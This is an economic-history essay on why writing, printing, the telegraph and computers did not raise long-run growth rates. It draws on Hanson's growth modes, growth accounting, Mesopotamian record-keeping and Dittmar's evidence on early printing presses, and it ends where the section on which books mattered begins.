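# Writing, printing, the telegraph and computers: information revolutions that left the growth rate unchanged

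## Growth rates, growth modes and the puzzle these inventions pose

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Some economists who have tried to reconstruct its whole course divide it into a few *growth modes*, very long periods in which total output doubles at a roughly steady interval. A *growth transition* is a rare jump from one mode to a much faster one. The rise of farming was one such transition, and the rise of industry was another.

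Writing, printing, the electric telegraph and the computer have no transition of their own in these accounts. This is odd, because people who rank inventions tend to put this kind near the top. Fallows (2013), in *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*, describes how The Atlantic magazine asked twelve scientists, historians, entrepreneurs and others which innovations had done most to shape modern life. The printing press came first, and ten of the twelve had it at or near the top of their lists. Semiconductor electronics came fourth, paper sixth, the internet ninth, the personal computer sixteenth and the telegraph twenty-sixth. One panelist put writing third. The steam engine, the usual emblem of the Industrial Revolution, came only tenth. (The panel was not ranking effects on growth, and Fallows admits that the order is debatable after the first few places.)

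The same puzzle appears in the much better figures for the modern United States. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones lists inventions from that period, including electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Many of them also made research more productive, yet apparently none changed the long-run rate. That rate is an average. The decade-by-decade figures for output per person that Hulten (2001) collects in *Total Factor Productivity* range from 1.6% to 3.4% a year between 1869 and 1989. Growth peaked in the 1950s and then fell in each of the next three decades, as American firms took up computers.

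### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the idea of a few steady growth modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson started from economic historian Bradford DeLong's series of world output and replaced its oldest entries with newer population estimates from genetics, which gave 54 data points from two million BC to the present. Hanson fitted two kinds of curve to these points. One adds up several exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. The other combines them more flexibly, so that a new mode can take over from an old one suddenly or gradually. Hanson later gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

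| Mode | Doubling time in the two fits | Rounded figure, 2008 | Growth in a century at the rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 to 230,000 years | 250,000 years | 0.03% |
| Farming | 860 to 909 years | 900 years | 8% |
| Industry | 6.3 to 15 years | 15 years | about a hundredfold |

The two fits agree closely on foraging and farming but not at all on industry. In the flexible fit, the world is still partway through a slow transition, so the industrial mode's underlying growth rate is faster than any yet observed. World output has in fact doubled about every fifteen years. That is faster than the American 2%, at which doubling takes 35 years, because it measures total output, which also rises with population, and because it covers the whole world.

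Because so few curves fit so much history, Hanson concludes that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the world economy were fundamental. Many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down as they approach the limit set by its total size. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else begins to grow at the new pace. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that whatever set off the transitions was "far more potent" than fire, writing, computers or plastics. Hanson added that no single technology had visibly accelerated world growth between 1950 and 2003, a period of enormous technical change.

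Other writers read the same record as one continuous acceleration rather than a series of steps, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains. The ancient data are too poor to rule out either reading.

In his paper, Hanson looked for things that were already growing at the industrial pace before the economy as a whole was, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. To Hanson this suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode was distinguished by a new way of creating and spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write for one another. This makes the puzzle harder, because if a new way of spreading knowledge can start a growth transition, printing and the telegraph look like obvious candidates.

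### A higher level or a faster rate

An invention can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow any faster afterwards. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% a year. One invention might raise output by 10% at once and leave growth at 2%. Another might add nothing at first but permanently raise growth to 3%.

| Years later | No invention | One-off gain of 10% | Growth of 3% |
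|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

After ten years the two inventions have enlarged their economies by the same amount, to within a third of a unit. After fifty years the economy with faster growth is nearly 50% larger than the other, and after a hundred it is 2.4 times as large. Economists call the one-off gain a *level effect* and the permanent change in the growth rate a *growth effect*.

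Level effects and growth effects are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table, because inventions spread slowly. If the same 10% gain arrives over twenty years, growth runs about half a percentage point above normal for that period and then drops back. While the invention is spreading, a level effect looks the same as a growth effect, so a decade or two of fast growth is weak evidence for either.

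A level effect of 10% equals about two years of growth at Hanson's industrial pace and about 124 years at the farming pace. An invention could therefore have put an ancient society more than a century ahead of where it would otherwise have been without changing its growth rate.

Not every growth effect is a growth transition. Going from 2% to 3% growth a year shortens the doubling time from 35 years to a little over 23, while the two transitions in Hanson's series shortened it about 250-fold and 60-fold. Hanson's curves can show that no transition occurred, which is a weaker finding than that growth didn't change. An invention that added a few hundredths of a percentage point to growth would be very hard to see in such data, though the addition would matter a good deal over several centuries.

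### Measuring what one invention adds

Output can rise with no new knowledge whatever, if people work longer hours or put up more buildings. To isolate the rest, economists use *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined. *Growth accounting* splits the growth of output into the part that comes from more inputs and the part that comes from higher TFP. Hulten sets out the standard method, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1957 and which in its simplest form counts only capital and labour:

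$$g_{TFP} = g_Q - s_K\,g_K - s_L\,g_L$$

Here $g_Q$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are capital's and labour's shares of income. According to Hulten, output in American private business grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1996, while capital grew by 3.7% and labour by 1.4%. If capital receives about a third of income, the growth in capital and labour accounts for roughly 2.2 percentage points of output growth, and the remaining 1.2 points are TFP.

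That last number is whatever the inputs don't explain, so it includes better organisation, data errors and anything the statisticians left out, as well as new technology. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", and Hulten agrees with the description.

Growth accounting can also work industry by industry, using *Hulten's theorem*. For small changes, a productivity gain in one industry raises total productivity by that gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces for final use). Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000 million crowns, and its couriers sell 20 million crowns' worth of deliveries a year. Better roads make the couriers 5% more productive, so they can carry the same letters with about 5% fewer horses and riders. This frees resources worth about 1 million crowns for other work, and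 total output rises by about 0.1% (5% times the 2% sales share). The rule also works for losses. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by about 2%.

Hanson makes a looser version of the same argument in his IEEE Spectrum article. In rich countries, communications, energy, transport and farming are each only a small percentage of the economy, so even a huge improvement confined to one of them cannot raise total growth much.

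The theorem holds only for small changes in an economy whose markets work efficiently, and some of these limits matter a lot for inventions that deal with knowledge. Baqaee and Farhi, in their *Research Agenda*, point out that electricity generation and Walmart each have sales equal to roughly 3% of US GDP, though losing most of the electricity would plainly be worse than losing most of Walmart. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), allowing for large changes almost tripled their estimate of the damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output.

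The theorem also takes an industry's productivity gain as given and doesn't explain where it came from. If a cheap printed manual teaches a miller to build a better mill, the gain appears in milling, and multiplying the printers' own gain by their sales would miss it. A small sales share is therefore good evidence that an invention did little directly, but much weaker evidence that it did little elsewhere.

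### Before 1800, count people

Nobody has the figures to do this kind of accounting for ancient Mesopotamia, or for the world in 1500. Income per person is the wrong measure to use instead for most of the period before about 1800, because economies were largely *Malthusian*, meaning that better technology ended up supporting more people rather than higher incomes.

The mechanism is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, who described it at the end of the eighteenth century. Suppose farmers learn to grow more grain on the same land. For a while each family eats better, and more of its children survive. When those children grow up, the same land is divided among more workers, so each produces less. Population keeps rising until income per person is back near its old low level, although total output is higher than before.

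DeLong's *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* estimates that technology improved by about 5% a century before 1500 and that population growth of about 10% a century cancelled the benefit. Ordinary people in 1500 lived about as well as ordinary people in 3000 BC, though elites had become far more comfortable. These figures fit DeLong's rule of thumb in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026) that technology growth equals growth in income per person plus half of population growth. By that rule, an invention that made a farming society 10% more productive would eventually have left it with about 20% more people, each as poor as before, so wages alone would not show the invention's effect.

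So the relevant measure of growth before 1800 is total output or, nearly equivalently, population. The two are not independent evidence, because DeLong built the early part of the output series from population estimates. Hanson justified using that series by arguing that new abilities had mostly led to more people.

Between the beginnings of farming, about 10,000 years ago, and the early seventeenth century, world population grew from about 5 million to about 500 million. The growth was somewhat uneven. The estimates that Equitable Growth reproduces from DeLong's work put world population at 265 million in the year 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750. Population therefore grew by about 10% a century from 1000 to 1500 and 23% a century from 1500 to 1750. DeLong's own guesses for the growth of technology follow a similar path: under 3% a century until 800, 8% a century from 800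 to 1600, 20% from 1600 to 1775, 80% from 1775 to 1875, and 2% a *year* since then. DeLong calls both the concept and the data behind these guesses shaky.

Growth did speed up in the centuries after Gutenberg began printing in the 1450s, though far less than it did with industry. We cannot tell from world totals how much of the increase came from printing rather than from ocean trade, American crops or other changes after 1500. But a constant growth rate from the first farmers to the first factories is too simple a baseline for testing the effect of any invention.

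### Store, copy, transmit, process

Information technology does several jobs, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others. A course page at the University of Missouri–St. Louis counts nine communication technologies among The Atlantic's fifty and sorts them into those that record messages and those that send them. For the cases here, a division into four jobs is more useful.

Writing *stores* knowledge, which means keeping it after the person who had it has forgotten it or died. A tablet or letter can also travel, but only as fast as whoever carries it, and a scribe takes about as long to write a second copy as the first.

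Printing *copies* knowledge, so people can find it in more places. Setting the type by hand takes the same labour for one copy or a thousand, so each extra copy costs little more than its paper, ink and press work.

To *transmit* knowledge is to move it from one place to another. Before the telegraph, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr told Fallows, "information could move no faster than a man on horseback", with a few exceptions such as smoke signals and pigeons, which were unreliable and carried very little. With the electric telegraph, the speed of a message no longer depended on the speed of a traveller. The telegraph did not store messages, and the only copy it produced was the one the receiving clerk wrote down.

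*Processing* knowledge means turning it into something nobody had before, such as a total from a column of figures or a route from a map. Before the computer, people did nearly all of this in their heads, with help from devices like the abacus and printed tables. Computers do it by following a procedure somebody has specified. With disks and networks attached, they also do the other three jobs, which makes them the broadest of the four inventions. But they do not do all of the thinking. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

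## Writing in the first states

Writing began as bookkeeping. People in southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, started to write between about 3300 and 3200 BC. They recorded such things as how much grain went to whom, or who was responsible for how many vessels of beer, according to Oracc's *Archaic Lexical Texts*. Their script, *proto-cuneiform*, used few verbs. An entry named a commodity and then a person or an office.

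The earliest tablets come from Uruk, in a region where towns had been growing since about 3500 BC. Englund's *Accounting in proto-cuneiform* estimates that the city covered 200 hectares in this period and that its population may have reached 40,000 or more. The city had to feed the workers who built its monumental centre and keep track of the grain.

### From tokens to tablets

People in the Near East had been counting with small clay objects for thousands of years before writing. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat named these objects tokens. Her *Tokens and Writing* describes their use around 7000 BC at 'Ain Ghazal, a settlement in Jordan, where a cone stood for a measure of grain.

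Shortly before 3300 BC, officials began enclosing sets of tokens in hollow clay balls and rolling carved seals over the outside. Nobody could then add, remove or check tokens without breaking the ball. On some balls, officials pressed the tokens into the outer surface so that the marks showed what was inside. Because the marks recorded the count, a flat piece of clay with the same marks could replace the ball and its tokens. These *numerical tablets* recorded quantities and little else. Scribes then added one or two signs for a commodity, such as textiles or butter oil, and at Uruk this grew into a full set of signs for goods, people and offices.

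Scholars disagree about how much of writing came from tokens. Schmandt-Besserat traced the number signs and many of the signs for goods to them. In a 1993 review (summarised in Buccellati 2005, *Abstracts*), Piotr Michalowski objected that the tokens vary too much, over too wide an area and too long a time, to have formed one system of signs. He also doubted that writing developed directly out of counting. Englund, who wrote *Archaic Bookkeeping* with Hans Nissen and Peter Damerow, accepts that Schmandt-Besserat read too much into the more elaborate tokens. But the marks that simple tokens left on the clay balls match the number signs on the tablets in shape and in how officials used them, so the written numbers, at least, almost certainly came from tokens.

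Englund's *The state of decipherment of proto-Elamite* counts more than 6,000 known proto-cuneiform tablets and fragments. About 85% are administrative, and nearly all the rest are *lexical lists*, which are lists of words arranged by theme. The share of lexical lists rises from less than 1% in the oldest group of tablets to nearly 20% in the next, so people first used writing almost exclusively for administration.

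### An account of bread and beer

One tablet, MSVO 4:66, was so useful for understanding the others that Englund compares it to the Rosetta Stone. It is a school exercise in the form of an account. The scribe listed quantities of grain products and beer, and beside each the amount of barley needed to make it. The basic unit of barley was about 25 litres.

| Product | Number | Barley for each, in units | Barley needed, in units |
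|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and other dry goods, six kinds | 60 | 1/5 | 12 |
| | 120 | 1/10 | 12 |
| | 120 | 1/15 | 8 |
| | 300 | 1/20 | 15 |
| | 600 | 1/25 | 24 |
| | 6,000 | 1/30 | 200 |
| Jars of beer, three kinds | 120 | about 1/4 | 31 |
| | 180 | 1/5 | 36 |
| | 300 | 1/15 | 20 |
| Total | | | 358 |

The total comes to about 9,000 litres of barley. The scribe calculated the malt for the beer separately, as three fifths of the beer's barley.

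Working officials used the same layout. MSVO 1:93, a real account from the town of Jemdet Nasr, uses it to list breads and beers with the barley for them, then lists animals, textiles, fish and strings of dried fruit. It ends with signs for the type of transaction ("ration"), the place or office concerned and the period covered.

An account like this would let an official supervise work without watching it. If the bakers had drawn 71 units of barley for the first five products in the table, they owed the storehouse 1,200 items of known sizes, and anyone who could read the tablet could check whether they had delivered them. (Englund thinks it likely, though not certain, that the figures show the grain actually used.)

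Rations worked on the same principle. The smallest share in the table, a thirtieth of a unit, regularly appears with a picture of the clay bowl that held a worker's standard daily ration. The scribes also used an artificial year of twelve 30-day months, and Englund concludes that one unit was one labourer's ration for a month. Three related tablets from Jemdet Nasr name 27 dependent labourers, probably captives. At the standard ration they would need 27 units a month, or about 675 litres, and an official could set the grain aside in advance. Scribes listed such labourers by sex and age, in the same format they used for livestock.

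### Making people pay at a distance

Suppose a village owes the temple forty measures of barley after each harvest. Without records, the temple relies on the word of the collector and the villagers, who each have a reason to misstate what was paid. The collector can keep ten measures and report that the village paid thirty, or the villagers can claim that they paid last year's barley in full to a collector who has since died. A tablet records the amounts owed and received, and a seal shows who vouched for them. A superior who has never visited the village can then compare the two amounts and demand the difference.

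With both debts and rations, somebody owes something now or later, and someone who was not there must be able to check. Not all of this accounting began with the first tablets. Englund finds no clear evidence in them of weights, or of silver as a standard of value, which became common only later in the third millennium BC.

Basu and Waymire (2006), in *Recordkeeping and Human Evolution*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. They predicted that lasting records appear when strangers begin to make complicated exchanges in which one side pays or delivers later, because memory is no longer enough. Basu, Kirk and Waymire (2009), in *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations*, found support for this theory in ethnographic data. Societies that record transactions also have more trade between strangers and a finer division of labour, but this is a correlation, and causation could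 run in either direction.

Basu and Dickhaut (2009), in *Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity*, therefore tested the causal claim in a laboratory. Miwa (2012), in *Economic Decision-Making and Accounting Recordkeeping*, describes the design in detail. An investor received 10 units of play money and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee then decided how much to give back. Both players could gain, but only if the investor trusted the trustee and the trustee repaid that trust. The same people played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be.

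The experimenters gave each player either one partner or five at once. They also let some players type notes into a box on the screen, while the rest could keep no notes.

When players could keep notes, 78% of those with five partners did, against 50% of those with one. Among players with five partners, trustees who could keep notes gave back a fair share (half of what they had received) more often than those who could not. Investors with notes also distinguished more sharply between good and bad partners, and in the second half of the game their returns varied less. In a small pilot with unpaid students, Miwa repeated the game with a fixed bookkeeping form in place of free notes and got broadly similar results, though the fall in variability was not statistically significant.

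Records can change how people treat one another as well as how much they remember. But the experiment is a better model of merchants than of the labourers in the Uruk accounts, because its players could refuse a deal and kept their notes private. The labourers probably had no such choice, and their superiors held the records.

### Records and the size of states

If records make taxes easier to collect, writing and states should appear together, in places with something worth taxing. The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that the type of crop mattered more than the size of the harvest. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps for months, so a collector can find it and carry it away. Many root crops can stay in the ground until the family needs them, and rot soon after they are dug up. In 2025 Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson used family trees of languages to reconstruct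 the order in which related societies gained or lost practices such as taxation and writing. They found that writing was likely to appear in societies that collected taxes and very unlikely to appear in those that did not.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, asked what writing did for states after that. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to score 285 societies in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to the eve of industrialisation, on nine characteristics. Four mainly concern size, such as the population of the state and of its capital. The other five cover writing, kinds of text, money, government and infrastructure. All nine tend to rise together, and a single combined score captures 77% of the variation. Shin and colleagues wanted to know which characteristics rise fastest at each stage.

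Shin and colleagues found three phases in the development of societies. Small societies mostly grow in size. After they reach the *Scale Threshold*, writing, texts and money develop quickly while growth in size is relatively slow. Beyond a later point, the *Information Threshold*, societies again grow mostly in size. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC, and Susiana, in south-western Iran, was near the Information Threshold around 3000 BC. They suggest that a state can grow only so far before poor record keeping holds it back, and that better records remove this limit.

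The pattern is only suggestive. The score that separates information from size captures only 6% of the variation, and Shin and colleagues located the thresholds mainly by inspecting graphs. The American societies in the sample mostly don't follow the pattern, and the sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs.

A state can also grow larger without any growth in the economy. When a king conquers a neighbouring valley, his state's population may double without any increase in the total number of people or in crop yields. Written records could therefore have removed a limit on the size of states while doing very little for the growth of world output.

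The Inca empire is an exception, because its officials governed millions of people in the Andes without a script in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. They kept accounts on *khipu*, sets of knotted cords on which the type and position of the knots stood for decimal numbers. Of the six American regions in the sample, only the Inca heartland around Cuzco passed the Information Threshold, and its information score was markedly low for its size. A large state evidently needs lasting records of numbers, but it can do without written sentences, which Uruk's first scribes hardly wrote either.

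### Population before and after 3300 BC

Better technology in this period mostly led to more people, so population is the best available test of whether writing sped up growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a widely used series of world population estimates, taking the figures for these millennia from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

| Period | World population, millions | Growth per century |
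|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 4000 BC | 5 to 7 | 3% |
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 7 to 14 | 7% |
| 3000 to 2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 7% |
| 2000 to 1000 BC | 27 to 50 | 6% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 13% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 5% |

Growth sped up in the fourth millennium BC, but writing existed only in the last three centuries of that millennium, and only in a few places. Growth was no faster over the next two thousand years. The growth rate roughly doubled in the first millennium BC, then fell back. It averaged between 7% and 8% a century over the four thousand years from 3000 BC to AD 1000, about the same as in the fourth millennium BC.

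The early population estimates are informed guesses. If the true populations in 4000 and 3000 BC could each have been 1.4 times higher or lower than estimated, growth in the fourth millennium could have been anything from almost nothing to 15% a century. The long average after 3000 BC is more reliable because an error in the starting population is spread over forty centuries. The same uncertainty about 3000 BC moves that average only between about 6.7% and 8.5% a century. The comparison is therefore weakest for the period before writing, and the growth rate could have doubled after writing appeared without the estimates showing it.

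A growth transition after 3000 BC would be visible in the population estimates. If growth had risen just fivefold, to 35% a century, the world would have had about 280 million people by 2000 BC, ten times the estimate and more than the estimate for AD 1000. Growth rose about sixtyfold in the change from farming to industry. A level effect would be too small to detect, since an invention that eventually allowed 20% more people to live would have added fewer than three million to the world of 3000 BC, well within the margin of error.

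World totals also obscure any change in Mesopotamia, which held only a small part of humanity. The local evidence is no better, because archaeologists estimate population from the area of settlements and date those settlements by pottery styles that lasted for centuries. Uruk kept expanding after 3000 BC, but surveys by Robert Adams and Hans Nissen show that many surrounding villages emptied at about the same time. Part of the city's growth therefore came from people moving in from the countryside.

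### Few scribes and few written techniques

Writing saved some labour directly, but administration used little labour to begin with. If it took up 2% of a city's labour and writing let half the staff do the same work, that would free 1% of the labour force, worth about 1% of output. The farming world as a whole grew by that much about every thirteen years.

Writing's larger effect was on who received the harvest. Tax records help a temple collect grain from farmers, but they don't make the fields yield more. Output may still rise if the temple spends the grain on canals, or on guards who keep raiders away. The gain could be considerable, but it would raise the level of output without raising its long-run growth rate unless something kept producing further improvements.

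Better techniques could have done that, but early writing had little to do with them. Farmers, potters and smiths learned their work by watching and doing. Few of them could read, since scribes needed long training and were a small minority everywhere in the ancient Near East. The early accounts also had hardly any verbs, so they could not have explained how to cast bronze. The people who improved techniques were mostly not the ones who could write, so it was hard to record a workshop's discoveries or to use written records in a workshop.

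A good counterargument is that writing lets knowledge accumulate. Scribes began with accounts, but they also copied lexical lists for centuries, and those lists may include the earliest known work of literature. By about 2100 BC Mesopotamian kings were issuing written laws, and by about 1800 BC students were solving what we would call quadratic equations. In the second century AD the astronomer Ptolemy, working in Egypt, used records of eclipses that Babylonian observers had made more than eight hundred years earlier. Nobody could have preserved those observations for so long by memory alone. If this accumulation is the main benefit of writing, the effect on growth should arrive late and build slowly, and comparing the centuries on either side of 3300 BC would miss it.

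We cannot tell from the population series whether writing raised the growth rate. Population grew faster in the first millennium BC, when alphabets made reading easier to learn, and writing may have contributed. But iron tools and large empires spread in the same centuries, and growth slowed again after AD 1 although people went on writing.

Writing did not always preserve what people knew. From around 3300 BC, scribes in Iran used their own script, proto-Elamite, for accounts much like those of Uruk. More than 1,600 of their tablets and fragments survive. The scribes stopped using the script around 3000 BC, and Englund finds no continuing tradition of writing there afterwards. A script that appeared in the region some eight centuries later had no obvious connection with the old one. Scholars still cannot read most of the words on the tablets, though they can follow many of the numbers because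 the scribes shared most of their number systems with Mesopotamia.

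## Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1600

In *A Farewell to Alms*, an economic history of the world, Clark (2006) estimates that before printing, a copyist doing plain work wrote about 3,000 words a day and took 136 days to copy a Bible. Handwriting also needed about twice as much space per word as modern print, so each book used more parchment or paper.

Printers in East Asia had used carved wooden blocks for centuries, and some Europeans used them too, when Johannes Gutenberg set up a press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. His main advance was a way of casting metal letters in large numbers. A printer could arrange the letters into a page, print as many copies as he wanted, then break up the page and use the same letters for the next one.

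### Cheaper books, and more of them

Book prices fell for more than a century. Writing in the LSE Business Review, economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold put the fall at 2.4% a year. Some of this came from changes in the kinds of book on sale, and books with similar content, format and illustrations fell by 1.7% a year. Over a hundred years, the first rate would cut a price by 91% and the second by 82%. Dutch prices fell by a similar amount, about fivefold after inflation between 1460 and 1550, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*. The English evidence is weaker because Clark could find only 32 book prices from before 1450.

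Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Output grew by around 1% a year on average, and they think lower prices and wider literacy explain the increase after 1450. AI Impacts calculated from their figures that output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years from then until 1800, which means annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%.

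The size of this change is uncertain. Buringh and van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of those that survive, with many corrections. For printed books, they multiplied the number of known titles by a cautious guess at the size of each print run. Still, printing seems to have made one industry grow faster for more than three centuries without speeding up growth in the rest of the economy.

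### A very small industry

Clark measures productivity in book production by dividing a building craftsman's wage by the price of a standard book. This is reasonable because nearly all the cost of a book was labour, including the work of making the paper. By this measure, productivity in England rose by 2.6% a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, or about thirteenfold in a century. It rose by 0.8% a year for the next hundred years, then did not rise again until the 1850s.

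Clark puts English output at about 20,000 volumes a year in the first decade of the sixteenth century, worth 0.02% of national income. By the 1550s it was about 100,000 volumes, worth 0.11%. By Hulten's theorem, the direct contribution to national productivity growth was therefore tiny at both dates:

$$2.6\% \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0005\% \text{ a year}$$

$$2.6\% \times 0.0011 \approx 0.003\% \text{ a year}$$

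Even with the larger share for the whole century, cheaper book production would have made England only about 0.3% richer by the 1550s. (A thirteenfold gain is not the small change that the theorem assumes, but the gain in any one year was small, and using the highest share for every year overstates the total.)

Productivity in turning raw cotton into cloth grew by 2.4% a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, slightly slower than in early printing. But cotton's share of national income was about 6%, more than fifty times that of books in the 1550s. English nailmakers became nearly seven times as productive between the early thirteenth century and the late eighteenth, but Clark finds that, as with printing, this had little effect on the economy because people spent so little on nails.

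The income shares for books are rough. Between the two dates, the number of volumes rose fivefold and their share of income rose slightly more, which is odd if books were getting cheaper. England also lagged behind Germany in printing, with presses in only 3 of its 165 towns by 1500, compared with 40 of 245 in Germany. But even if the true share were ten times as large, the contribution would be only 0.03 percentage points a year.

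The calculation leaves out any gains that books brought to other trades, and national figures are little help in measuring them. Clark also estimates the efficiency of the whole English economy and finds no appreciable effect from printing before the 1650s. But his series has large unexplained swings. It rose from 55% of its 1860s level around 1300 to 88% around 1450, and was lower again by 1600. Swings of that size would hide a gain of 0.3%, or even one of 5%.

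### Arithmetic for merchants

Printed books were useful to merchants. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Printers published hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550 (Dittmar 2011, *Information Technology and Economic Change*). The manuals taught readers to calculate interest, convert currencies and divide profits, and some included tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a merchant records each transaction in two accounts, so that many mistakes show up as totals that do not match.

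Suppose three merchants put 200, 300 and 500 ducats into a voyage that makes a profit of 150. A clerk who has studied a printed arithmetic textbook can work out that their shares are 30, 45 and 75. If they all trust the answer, they may pool their money again for a larger ship. The resulting gain appears in trade and shipping rather than in publishing, which received only the price of a small book.

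Manufacturing probably gained less from printing. New industrial techniques spread mainly when skilled workers moved, and printing itself spread this way. Printers kept secret the precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony they used for type. The first known manual on making type did not appear until 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's first press.

Many of the benefits also stayed close to the press. Books were heavy, and damp ruined them. In the late sixteenth century, the journey of about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added 20% to a book's price. It was often easier to reprint a book than to ship it. Pamphlets, price lists and other small items travelled even less. The printer's shop was a meeting place for scholars, merchants and craftsmen who would otherwise have had little to do with one another. If these local benefits mattered for the economy, cities with presses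 should have grown faster than cities without them.

### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar identified 205 cities where printers had set up a press by 1500 and compared their growth with that of other European cities. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew by about 20 percentage points more on average. The gap remained when he controlled for a city's size and country, and for whether it was a royal capital or had a university, a port or a navigable river. In the century before 1500, the same cities had no statistically significant growth advantage over others.

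But printers looked for customers and lenders, so they may have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an *instrument*, which is something that affected whether a city got a press but had no other connection with its later growth. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the secret of casting type from Gutenberg's circle or their former apprentices, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early.

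The method compares two effects of distance from Mainz. A city about 2.7 times as far away as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew about 3% less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through presses, then presses must account for the whole difference in growth. Dividing 3 by 6 gives an effect of about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. Dittmar's unrounded figures give 0.58, which means that a press made a city 78% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been.

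The table converts his main estimates to percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, worked out from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Extra size by 1600 with an early press | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 495 cities, with controls | 21% | 7% to 36% |
| 202 cities with figures for every century from 1300 to 1800 | 40% | 5% to 88% |
| 410 cities, using distance from Mainz | 78% | 1% to 215% |
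| 45 ports | about 300% | 76% to about 800% |
| 157 cities without ports | 11% | −18% to 48% |

The abstract of the published paper puts the advantage at 60%. *Information technology and economic change*, Dittmar's column on an earlier version, gives the same figure for the distance method. All of these estimates are positive, but the one that best deals with printers' choices is very imprecise, and its range only just excludes zero.

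The distance method also works only if being near Mainz gave cities no other advantage after 1500. Dittmar found no link between a city's distance from Mainz and its growth in the previous century, its size in 1500, or whether it had a university. He also repeated the analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant results. These checks support the assumption, but they cannot rule out a change after 1500, such as a shift in trade routes, that happened to favour cities near the Rhine.

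The benefit was heavily concentrated in ports. Ports with early presses grew to about four times the size of similar ports without them, while the effect inland was small and statistically insignificant. This fits the idea that merchants' manuals mattered, since people who traded over long distances by sea had the most use for them. Printers had not simply favoured ports, either: 36% of the ports in this sample had a press by 1500, against 43% of the other cities. But only 16 ports had one, so a few unusual cities could have had a large influence. (London was not the explanation, because the results held when Dittmar left out the English cities.)

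With controls, cities with early presses had an advantage of 21% by 1600, 30% by 1700 and 35% by 1800, so most of the gain came early. That looks more like a level effect than a permanent increase in growth, although the sample of cities changes somewhat between the dates. Without controls, the advantage had shrunk to about 7 percentage points by 1800. In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others over these three centuries, partly because of religious wars. Dittmar links those wars to printing, which had helped to spread the Reformation that led to them.

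### Could cities have grown at each other's expense?

City populations grew mainly through migration, because more people died in cities than were born there. So a city with a press might have grown by attracting people who would otherwise have gone to another city. Suppose two cities of 10,000 people would each have grown to 12,000 without a press. If one gets a press and attracts 1,000 people who would have gone to the other, they grow to 13,000 and 11,000 instead. The city with the press is then 18% larger than the other, but their combined population is still 24,000.

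Cities with presses probably drew some of their growth from other cities. Dittmar notes that presses attracted booksellers, translators, paper mills, students and universities, and at least some of these must have come from elsewhere in Europe. He estimates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of all European city growth from 1500 to 1600. This assumes that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, and he offers evidence for that in an appendix. If the assumption is wrong, those percentages are too high, and so are the estimates in the table.

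City size is also an imperfect measure of output. Dittmar uses it because nobody has figures for income by city, and the wage records cover only about twenty cities. A more productive city can pay better and so attract people, but people also move to a city because a king spends his taxes there. In Dittmar's own results, being a capital made a city about 2.6 times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been, a far bigger effect than the 21% he finds for an early press. He controls for capitals, but other cities may also have grown for reasons that had little to do with productivity.

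### Which books mattered

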